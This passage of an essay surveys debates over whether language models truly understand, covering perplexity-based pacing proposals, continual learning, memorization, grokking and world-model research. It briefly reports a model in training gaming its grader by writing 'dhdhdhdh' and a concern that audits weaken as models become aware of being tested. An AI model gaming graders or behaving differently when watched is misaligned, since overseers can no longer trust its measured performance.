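| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 1.43 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 1.31 | Productive use of written intermediate reasoning |
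| below 0.80 | below 1.15 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 1.10 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.98 to 1.01 | Further new abilities, of a kind he can't specify |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. According to Pachocki, after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, the answers began to come one after another. He thinks deep learning research may be next. Simple ideas in that field have often gone unnoticed for years, and he says AI could bring a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

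Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, made the same point more sharply: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This limits what the table can prove. OpenAI matched abilities to losses afterwards, using a handful of points from years in which almost everything about its models was improving. The matches fit the view that lower loss brings new abilities, but any other quantity that changed steadily over the same period would have fitted as well.

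If new abilities appear unpredictably as loss falls, and developers may not be testing for them, then waiting for evaluations to reveal a dangerous ability is a poor safety policy. Pachocki therefore proposes that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expects current auditing methods to become less effective as models become more aware of being tested.

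The proposal is still an outline. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist named no first limit and no date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal leaves open who would verify the milestone.

### How steep is the fall?

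METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, analysed the figures within days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would take under five months at the new rate and more than two and a half years at the old one.

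An acceleration of that size suggests that AI might already be speeding up its own development. gw (2026), a LessWrong user, argues instead in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. The acceleration coincides with a base model nicknamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that the company then had a backlog of ideas and computing power to use up. Pachocki's account is closer to gw's. In a footnote, he attributes the steeper curve mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI doing the work. If gw is right, the slope should ease as the backlog clears, and a few more models would help to show whether it does.

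The measurements may also be unreliable. The test set is small and contains only code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as coming from a fixed snapshot of the company's codebase. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. It may be a poor guide to newer ones too. Raschka mentions that laboratories keep adjusting how much code goes into the training data, and a developer who adds more will lower the loss on code even if the model improves at nothing else.

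OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so a model that compresses the file as well as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. A real improvement of 10% would then look like no improvement. Measuring bits per byte of the original file would avoid this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but doesn't rule it out. A single switch in 2024 could have hidden progress in the years that followed, but it couldn't have produced a drop that began in 2026.

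Anthropic, a competitor, has provided some corroboration. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who co-led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published the company's loss curve in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss falls over time for both companies. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Laboratories use different data and tokenizers, so comparing the levels of the two curves reveals little about who is ahead.

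### The flat years

The part of OpenAI's chart before the bend is the hardest to reconcile with this view, because the models became far more capable while their loss barely changed. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model. METR estimates the length of programming task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the figure for GPT-5.2. So OpenAI's models went from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a 90-fold increase, while their base models hardly got better at predicting code. The highest estimates are very noisy, but not noisy enough to explain an increase that large.

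Most of the gain came from post-training, above all the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that when base-model loss stays the same, the index for reasoning models with published weights rises 52% as fast as the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading closed models, which he thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

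Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki acknowledging that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. He answers that pretraining creates latent abilities and later training brings them out. GPT-4 could already make productive use of written reasoning, which encouraged OpenAI to train for it. That may be right, but it weakens the claim, because loss then tracks what later training could bring out of a model rather than what the finished system can do. Nobody can tell from the loss curve in advance what later training could bring out.

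Pachocki also says that small improvements in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as loss nears its floor. The detective novel example gives this some support. Suppose that one model has absorbed the style of such books and gives the culprit's name a probability of 10%, while a better model follows the plot and gives it 90%. The better model's loss on that token is lower by 2.2 units. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference is 0.00002, far too small to see on a chart. Following the plot would help with other tokens too, but few tokens in any text require real thought. A large difference in understanding could therefore produce only a tiny difference in loss.

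The same arithmetic works against the optimists, because a visible fall in loss could come entirely from easy tokens. The claim about larger leaps is also hard to test, because nobody knows where the floor is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 was nearly half of the possible reduction. If the floor is 0.30, it was about a quarter. A low loss doesn't guarantee truth either, a point PYMNTS attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind. A perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce people's mistakes.

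### A compressor or a compressed product?

Patel's Skeptic drew on Einstein and relativity to argue that the training procedure is the compressor and the language model is only its product. This objection would hold even if every measurement were perfect.

Only some ways of compressing a record help predict what lies outside it. A stenographer shortens a speech by replacing common words and sounds with quick strokes. She can do this perfectly without understanding the speech, and her notes don't help her predict what the speaker will say tomorrow. Johannes Kepler replaced Tycho Brahe's long lists of the positions of Mars with an ellipse and a rule for how fast the planet moves along it. His version was much shorter than any shorthand for the same lists could have been, and it also gave the position of Mars on nights when Brahe had not looked.

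Held-out loss tests for something like the second kind. A model that predicts new text well must have captured regularities that hold beyond its training data, though these may be anything from common phrases to the laws of physics. So the Skeptic can't dismiss the product as shorthand, but he can still question whether the model could discover anything new. Someone who has Kepler's laws can predict where Mars will be without being able to discover any laws. If language models are like that person, they may understand much of what people already know and still be unable to add to it.

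The best reply comes from in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve as it reads even though its weights don't change. Pachocki credits GPT-3 with the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and Chinchilla's results with photographs and speech show the same thing in terms of compression. Chinchilla hadn't been fitted to the sound files, so it had to find their regularities within 2,048 bytes at a time, which makes it a compressor itself as well as the product of one. On this account, training produced something that learns, much as evolution produced Einstein's brain, and we still credit Einstein with relativity.

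I don't think this settles the matter in the optimists' favour.

Much of the compression of speech can come from noticing that each sound sample is close to the one before, which is a far simpler discovery than relativity. Chollet could add that the model learned its methods of adapting in training and merely retrieves the right one. Still, the reply changes the question from whether a language model can compress new experience at all to how much structure it can find there and how widely the method works. One clear limit is that what a model works out from its prompt does not change its weights, so the next conversation starts without it unless someone saves it and supplies it again.

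## The view that models cannot yet learn as people do

People who hold the middle position think this forgetting between conversations is a large part of why language models fall short of general intelligence. They agree with the optimists that pretraining produces real understanding. They also accept Chollet's point that high scores on practised tasks are weak evidence of how well a system masters new ones. They usually think models lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skills during use, after training.

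Developers can't simply keep training a model after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a network's knowledge is spread across all its weights, so adjusting them to fit something new can erase what they stored before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. People forget too, but gradually. The brain seems to use two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly, much like an artificial network in training. A language model has only the slow system, which developers train in large batches before release.

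### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, holds this view and is also among the optimists. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that they did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

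To explain this, Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes all the techniques and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations on them. He suspected that developers also, without quite meaning to, choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on at release, so the scores would overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

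Evolution may explain part of people's advantage in learning. Sutskever granted this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours isn't starting from nothing. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution had no time to prepare us for those. He concluded that our brains may simply have a better way of learning. Part of it may be an inner sense of how things are going, which reinforcement learning researchers call a value function. The teenager notices a bad turn at once, while a model trained in the simplest way learns nothing until someone grades the finished attempt. Still, Sutskever thought a value function would mainly make training more efficient, and he considered poor generalization the deeper problem.

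The point about mathematics is a good answer to anyone who credits evolution with everything. But Sutskever called the gap in generalization "super obvious" and didn't measure it. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge them. His company also depends on those ideas being right.

He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Companies loved it because they could put in more data and computing power and be fairly sure of getting a better model. Now data is running out, and he didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", though companies might still earn enormous revenue from them. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

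This forecast still gives reason for concern. Sutskever imagines the eventual system as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Patel pointed out that copies of it could learn different jobs at the same time and then merge what they had learned, which people can't do. The result would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own design.

### Karpathy's missing parts

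A month earlier, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, had given a more detailed diagnosis in Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy compared AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, to interns. He said nobody would hire an agent, partly because you can't tell it something and expect it to remember.

Karpathy described the knowledge in a model's weights as a "hazy recollection" of its training data, and the contents of the prompt as working memory. Patel illustrated the difference with figures for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can store only about 0.07 bits per token. While reading a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, about 35 million times as much. People move things from working memory into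 long-term memory, and Karpathy guessed that much of this happens during sleep. He imagined a model that would review the day's events, generate practice material from them and train a small set of extra weights for each user.

One obstacle is that models repeat themselves. Karpathy said that if you ask a model to reflect on the same book chapter ten times, you get much the same reflection each time. A model that trains on too much of its own output becomes even less varied and eventually deteriorates.

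He was just as dissatisfied with reinforcement learning, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw". Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. At that success rate, each grade provides about 0.2 bits of information on average, and it is the only feedback on the whole attempt. A person would go back over the solution and work out which steps had helped. Developers can use a second model to grade the steps, but Karpathy recalled a case in which the model in training ended up writing "dhdhdhdh" and the grader gave it full marks.

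Karpathy comes closest to Chollet when he complains that models remember too much. A model can recite a random string after one or two training passes, but people can't, so they have to look for patterns. He would like to strip out most of the stored facts and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters that looks things up as needed. Unlike Chollet, he believes that pretraining already builds this core. He said that as the network learns to predict text, it picks up both facts and general procedures, and that these procedures include the ability to learn from a prompt.

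His best evidence came from nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines he had just written to build a small ChatGPT-like system. Coding agents were little help with it. He had written his own routine for keeping eight chips synchronized, and the models kept suggesting the standard one. He concluded that they were poor at code nobody had written before, which AI research needs. He thought fixing all this would take about a decade, but admitted that the figure was intuition.

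### Why teach each skill separately?

Patel (2025) observed in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the laboratories were paying a supply chain of companies to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the effort to expert systems, earlier AI programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules, though specialists now supply worked examples instead.

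Patel also described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point that people are valuable because nobody has to build one training process for the way a laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task.

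Teaching a skill once, during training, might still be more efficient than having every copy learn it on the job. Patel accepted this for common tools but thought that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. Others had told him that the laboratories only need to build an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to learn from experience. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. He added that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so this plan would give the laboratories no reason to train models to make them.

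Laboratories probably teach models to make slides and use Excel because customers pay for those skills now. A laboratory could do this even if it expected human-like learners in three years. Its spending therefore shows at most that it doesn't expect such a learner very soon. Patel's argument is stronger as an account of what current models lack than as evidence about when they will gain it.

Patel forecast AGI within a decade or two. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years. He doubted that the first company to make progress would pull far ahead, because rivals would copy it. He also expected diminishing returns from experience, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a great deal on the job and the millionth perhaps seeing little that the others had missed.

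### Fast progress where practice is cheap

On this view, progress should be fast wherever a model can practise a task many times and a computer can check the result, and slow elsewhere. That differs from what one would expect if lower loss raised understanding across the board, or if models could only retrieve what they had stored. (Chollet has moved close to it in his explanation of coding agents.)

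In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel added that fast progress on a task requires it to be "grindable" as well as easy to check. It is easy to check whether a model using a computer has ordered the right item from a shop, yet progress in computer use had been much slower than in coding and mathematics. Patel thinks this is because developers can't easily have many agents practise the task at once. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and let them all try to add the same feature. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout, and building replicas of websites takes a lot of labour. He concedes that computer use also suffers from poorer training data and that video fills up the prompt quickly, so the comparison with coding is suggestive at best.

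Coding, which can be both checked and repeated, improved far faster than Karpathy had expected. On 26 December 2025, ten weeks after the interview, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (Alberto 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). By February he was saying that agents had barely worked before December and had since become reliable (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*). One had taken 30 minutes to build a video analysis dashboard that would have been a weekend's work three months earlier. In March Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying, "I don't think I've typed like a line of code probably since December." Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that many others changed their minds too.

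Karpathy attributed the improvement to better models that could stay on task for longer. Neither change requires continual learning, so he may still be right about which parts are missing. But he was wrong to infer from this that agents would need a decade of work, because within three months they were doing most of his programming without those parts.

Karpathy joined Anthropic in May to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research (Buntz, 2026, *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*). By Patel's own test, some of that research suits current models well. A pretraining experiment produces a loss figure that a computer can read, and a small experiment takes little compute to repeat. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips. Patel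 replied that people adopted the idea only as it was shown to work at larger and larger scales. Even so, a model might help find a better learning algorithm without being a good learner itself, so Patel's dismissal of the automated researcher seems too quick.

AI shows signs of rapid gains in other work that computers can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports a stream of new mathematical proofs, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as the 2021–2025 average, though this is the company's own figure and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

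### Notes, long prompts and retraining

Models may not need continual learning, a reply that Patel presents fairly but doubts. Training may use data extremely inefficiently, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The model's usefulness then depends on how well it learns within a session, and that has been improving. Employers often say that a new hire takes six months to become useful. If six months of experience fitted into the prompt, the weights might never need to change.

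Someone who takes in words at speaking pace, about 12,000 tokens an hour, gets through roughly 12 million tokens in six months of full-time work. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, a model would need about 4 terabytes of working memory to hold them, not counting anything the person saw. That is a lot, but newer designs handle long prompts more efficiently, and no worker needs to remember every word. It is less clear that a model with all those tokens in its prompt would act like someone with six months' experience, as it might act more like a newcomer with excellent notes.

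Notes already work very well for short tasks. GPT-6 Astra reached its near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games only with the help of OpenAI's memory features, which left its weights unchanged. But a job lasts much longer than a game, and the biologist's ability to recognize macrophages is harder to write down than a game's rules, which fit on a page.

Regular retraining keeps a model fairly current, but it does little to teach it what is known in only one office, unless the developer can collect that knowledge too. Millidge suggested to Patel that agents might do jobs and send what they learn back to a central model, which would train on it in batches. The central model would then learn continually, though with a delay, and from more varied experience than any person has. Patel complains that the laboratories currently throw this data away.

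Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is sceptical of any system that stops learning. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes his view that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent must constantly update its approximations. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also optimistic. Transformer quotes him as saying that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Around mid-2026, Patel was still calling it the next big breakthrough.

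## How much language models store and how much they generalize

All three positions include claims about what a model's weights hold after training, which researchers can partly measure. They can count how much training text a model reproduces and calculate how much it could store. In small models, they can also work out which procedure the network uses.

### What models recite

The usual test for memorization is to give a model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counted a passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. By this standard, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Models reproduced more when they were larger, when passages appeared more often in the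 data, or when prompts were longer.

A good model might guess the continuation without having memorized it, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a version of GPT-2 trained on different text. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A model of similar size trained on the passages completed 40%. The critics are therefore right that models memorize a lot of text, and that bigger models memorize more.

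Language models memorize text very unevenly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the right 50 tokens next. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least one in a thousand, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. In a novel published after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came near the threshold.

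About 0.6% of random passages from a large collection of books passed the test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But the model had memorized about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel and nearly all of *1984*. It had memorized less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, and most of the 200 books tested were closer to that figure. Commercial models from 2025 show the same pattern. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the same *Harry Potter* novel when asked only to continue the text. Most of their tests on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

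Language models probably retain famous books because so many web pages repeat them. The legal scholar Matthew Sag points out in *The Fallacy of Compression* that this makes Chiang's JPEG a poor comparison. A JPEG discards the same kind of detail from every picture, while a language model may keep one book whole and lose nearly all of another.

### How much room there is

Extraction tests give only a minimum for how much text a model has memorized, because a longer prompt can bring out text that a shorter one misses. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Finding a maximum requires estimating how much the weights can hold.

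Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models can store by training small models on random sequences of 64 tokens (*How much do language models memorize?*). Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits of information, which makes 704 bits per sequence. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorizing them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

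Now take a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

$$\frac{8\times10^{9}\times 3.6\ \text{bits}}{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}} \approx 0.002\ \text{bits per token}$$

The total is 3.6 gigabytes. Encoding text exactly with Chinchilla takes about 2.85 bits per token. At that rate, the weights could hold at most one token in 1,500, even if they held nothing else.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the set-up. The largest model in the noise experiments had 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than the model in the example. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, from tests with invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gets about 0.8 from its own models and random data. But the conclusion doesn't depend on any of these estimates. If each parameter takes up 16 bits and the model could use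 all 16 for storage, it would still have less than 0.01 bits per token.

So a language model can't be a copy of its corpus, even a blurry one that keeps a little of every page. It could still be a store of templates, like Chollet's millions of small programs. If a template takes 10,000 bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of code, 3.6 gigabytes has room for almost three million. Nobody knows how many bits a template takes up inside a network, but limited capacity alone doesn't rule out Chollet's view.

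### Why a good learner memorizes rare cases

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a good learner may need to memorize in order to generalize, though people often treat the two as opposites.

Suppose a program learns to label photographs of animals. The label "bird" covers many subgroups, such as birds in flight and birds half hidden by leaves. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so many appear only once in the training set. Remembering one of these single examples is useless if it is an outlier or a labelling mistake, but it helps if the same subgroup turns up again. The program can't tell which from one example, so the best policy is to memorize them all. Feldman calculated the effect for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples were the only one from their subgroup, and a learner that failed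 to memorize them had an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested whether memorizing training examples helps a network classify new ones, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on different random subsets and counted an image as memorized if networks labelled it correctly much more often when it was in their training set. About 32% of the images met their threshold. Removing those images lowered accuracy on new photographs by 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but if memorizing those images did not help with new photographs, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing the random set did.

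Unlike Hutter's lookup table, which recalls only exact repeats, these networks use a memorized photograph to recognize similar ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. So evidence that a model has memorized something is weak evidence that it has failed to generalize.

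### How a network replaces memory with a rule

In 2022 researchers at OpenAI described small networks that first memorized their training examples and failed on new ones, then much later began to get the new ones right. They called this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues analyzed the internals of one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) to see what had changed. The network had learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, here 113, as hours on a clock do at 12. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

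The network had turned addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The network does this with sines and cosines. It represents a number $a$ as $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It represents $b$ in the same way and combines the two:

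$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

A matching formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which equals 1 when $c$ is right. With $k=1$, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for several values of $k$, and only the right answer scores high for all of them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the network's internal signals and seeing how its answers changed.

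The network's test results improved suddenly, but the change inside it was gradual. The network first memorized answers, then developed the rotation method over thousands of passes through the data. Its performance on new sums stayed poor during that time and improved only as it lost the memorized answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the switch to a penalty on large weights in this kind of training. The rotation method can produce confident answers with smaller weights than a memorized table needs, so the penalty slowly shifts the network towards that method.

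*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a similar method in networks that learned modular multiplication. The networks convert each number to an exponent, which turns multiplication into addition, and then add the exponents on a clock. Earlier studies had suggested that these networks used a messier method, but those studies relied on mathematics suited to addition. So researchers can miss a simple rule that a network has learned.

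Chollet accepts that networks can do this. Modular addition is an easy case because one short rule covers every sum, so it doesn't show how often large language models find such rules in ordinary text.

### Separating rules from memory

Nobody knows the exact rules that generate ordinary text, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's success comes from learning rules. To avoid this problem, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) invented a language in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. It has 60 words in six classes of ten. Every sentence contains one word from each of classes A to E, in that order, and a word from class U at the beginning or end.

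Specifying a sentence takes $6\log_2 60 = 35.44$ bits with no knowledge of the language and $1 + 6\log_2 10 = 20.93$ bits with perfect knowledge of the grammar. Of those 20.93 bits, one gives the position of the U word and the rest give the choice of six words. No rule can reduce the number further, so a model that needs fewer bits for its training sentences must have memorized those particular sentences.

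Wang and colleagues trained tiny models on half of the possible ABCDE combinations. Early in training, the number of bits needed for training sentences and for new ones fell together towards 20.93. Later, the larger models went below that level on the training sentences and became worse at the new ones. They generalized before they memorized, which is the reverse of grokking. This may be partly because the networks had no penalty on large weights.

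The result also seems to contradict a finding by Morris and colleagues, but the two teams varied different things. Morris and colleagues reported that models trained on real text memorize until they are full and only then begin to generalize. They compared datasets of different sizes and found that performance on new text improved only when the dataset was too large for the model to store in its weights. Wang and colleagues tracked each model over about 128 passes through the same million sentences.

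Large language models typically train on most of their text only once or a few times, and the text exceeds their capacity by a factor of a thousand or more. Both experiments suggest that models generalize under those conditions. When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates and used enough data, their models completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training data. Llama's memorization of *Harry Potter* is therefore more likely a result of repeated text in its training data than a sign of how it handles ordinary text.

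### What lies behind a reasoning answer

A model that generalizes might still do so using stored templates. To find the sources of models' reasoning, Laura Ruis and colleagues ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using influence functions, which estimate how much a training document raised or lowered the probability of a given answer.

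The documents that most influenced a model's answers to factual questions often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For mathematics, the most influential documents hardly ever contained the answer. The same documents tended to matter for all problems of a type, even when the numbers differed, and many of them described a method. For example, a page with code for calculating the slope of a line could influence the answers to many slope problems.

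This is good evidence that the models weren't looking up stored answers to these problems. Chollet would expect roughly the same result, since a slope template learned from pages about slopes would also produce it. All the problems had well-known methods, so the study didn't test whether the models could build a method that nobody had shown them. The ranking was also approximate and covered only a sample of the pretraining data.

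### What interpolation means

Chollet says that models blend their templates, which he calls interpolation. In the strict geometric sense, however, language models hardly ever interpolate, as Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They counted a new case as interpolation only if it lies inside the convex hull of the training cases. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around pins.

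A point inside the hull can't stick out in any direction, and more dimensions mean more directions. With 1,000 training cases, each described by 1,000 independent numbers, a new case has only about a 14% chance of falling within the range already seen on every number. To be inside the hull, it must also fall within the range already seen for every combination of those numbers. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull if there are fewer than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. That threshold is 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about $10^{147}$ for 1,000. Balestriero and colleagues found that new images in standard datasets also fell outside the hull, and that using a network's internal representations instead of pixels didn't generally change this.

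Chollet answers that by "interpolation" he means moving along a manifold, a curved surface on which the meaningful cases lie, rather than averaging raw data. He draws this distinction in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits gives an unreadable overlap, while moving from one to the other along the surface a network has learned gives a series of readable digits.

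A circle shows how both sides can be right. If all the training cases lie on a circle, any new point on the circle is outside the polygon that joins them, so it is extrapolation in the strict sense. But the new point also lies between two training cases along the circle, so it can be called interpolation too.

The answer preserves Chollet's claim but makes it much weaker, because what a network can do by interpolating depends on which surface it has learned. A network that has arranged 113 numbers on a circle can be said to interpolate when it adds them, and it gets sums right that it has never seen. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* uses "interpolating from structure" to explain why language models generalize well. To show that interpolation is a limit, critics have to say in advance which cases lie off the surface.

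Wang and colleagues tested this looser kind of interpolation with another invented language, in which words of class M always precede words of class N, and P words precede Q words. They picked points inside a trained network between the centre of the M words and the centre of the P words, where no real word lay. After only two or three passes through the data, the network predicted N words from points near M and Q words from points near P, with a smooth change in between. Critics often mention memorization and interpolation together, but with hundreds more passes, the largest model memorized its training sentences, and this destroyed the interpolation. In the end, the model no longer predicted N words even from the centre of the M words.

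### Looking for a model of the world

The optimists claim that a good predictor captures whatever produced its data. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello. They trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from millions of random games, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to suggest legal moves almost every time. They then trained a model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games. This model still made almost no mistakes in games that began with the excluded move, which memorizing games couldn't explain.

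Li and colleagues next trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what was on each square from the model's internal signals. Its error rate was about 2%, compared with 26% when it used signals from an untrained model. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so they also altered the signals to represent a different board. The model then suggested moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

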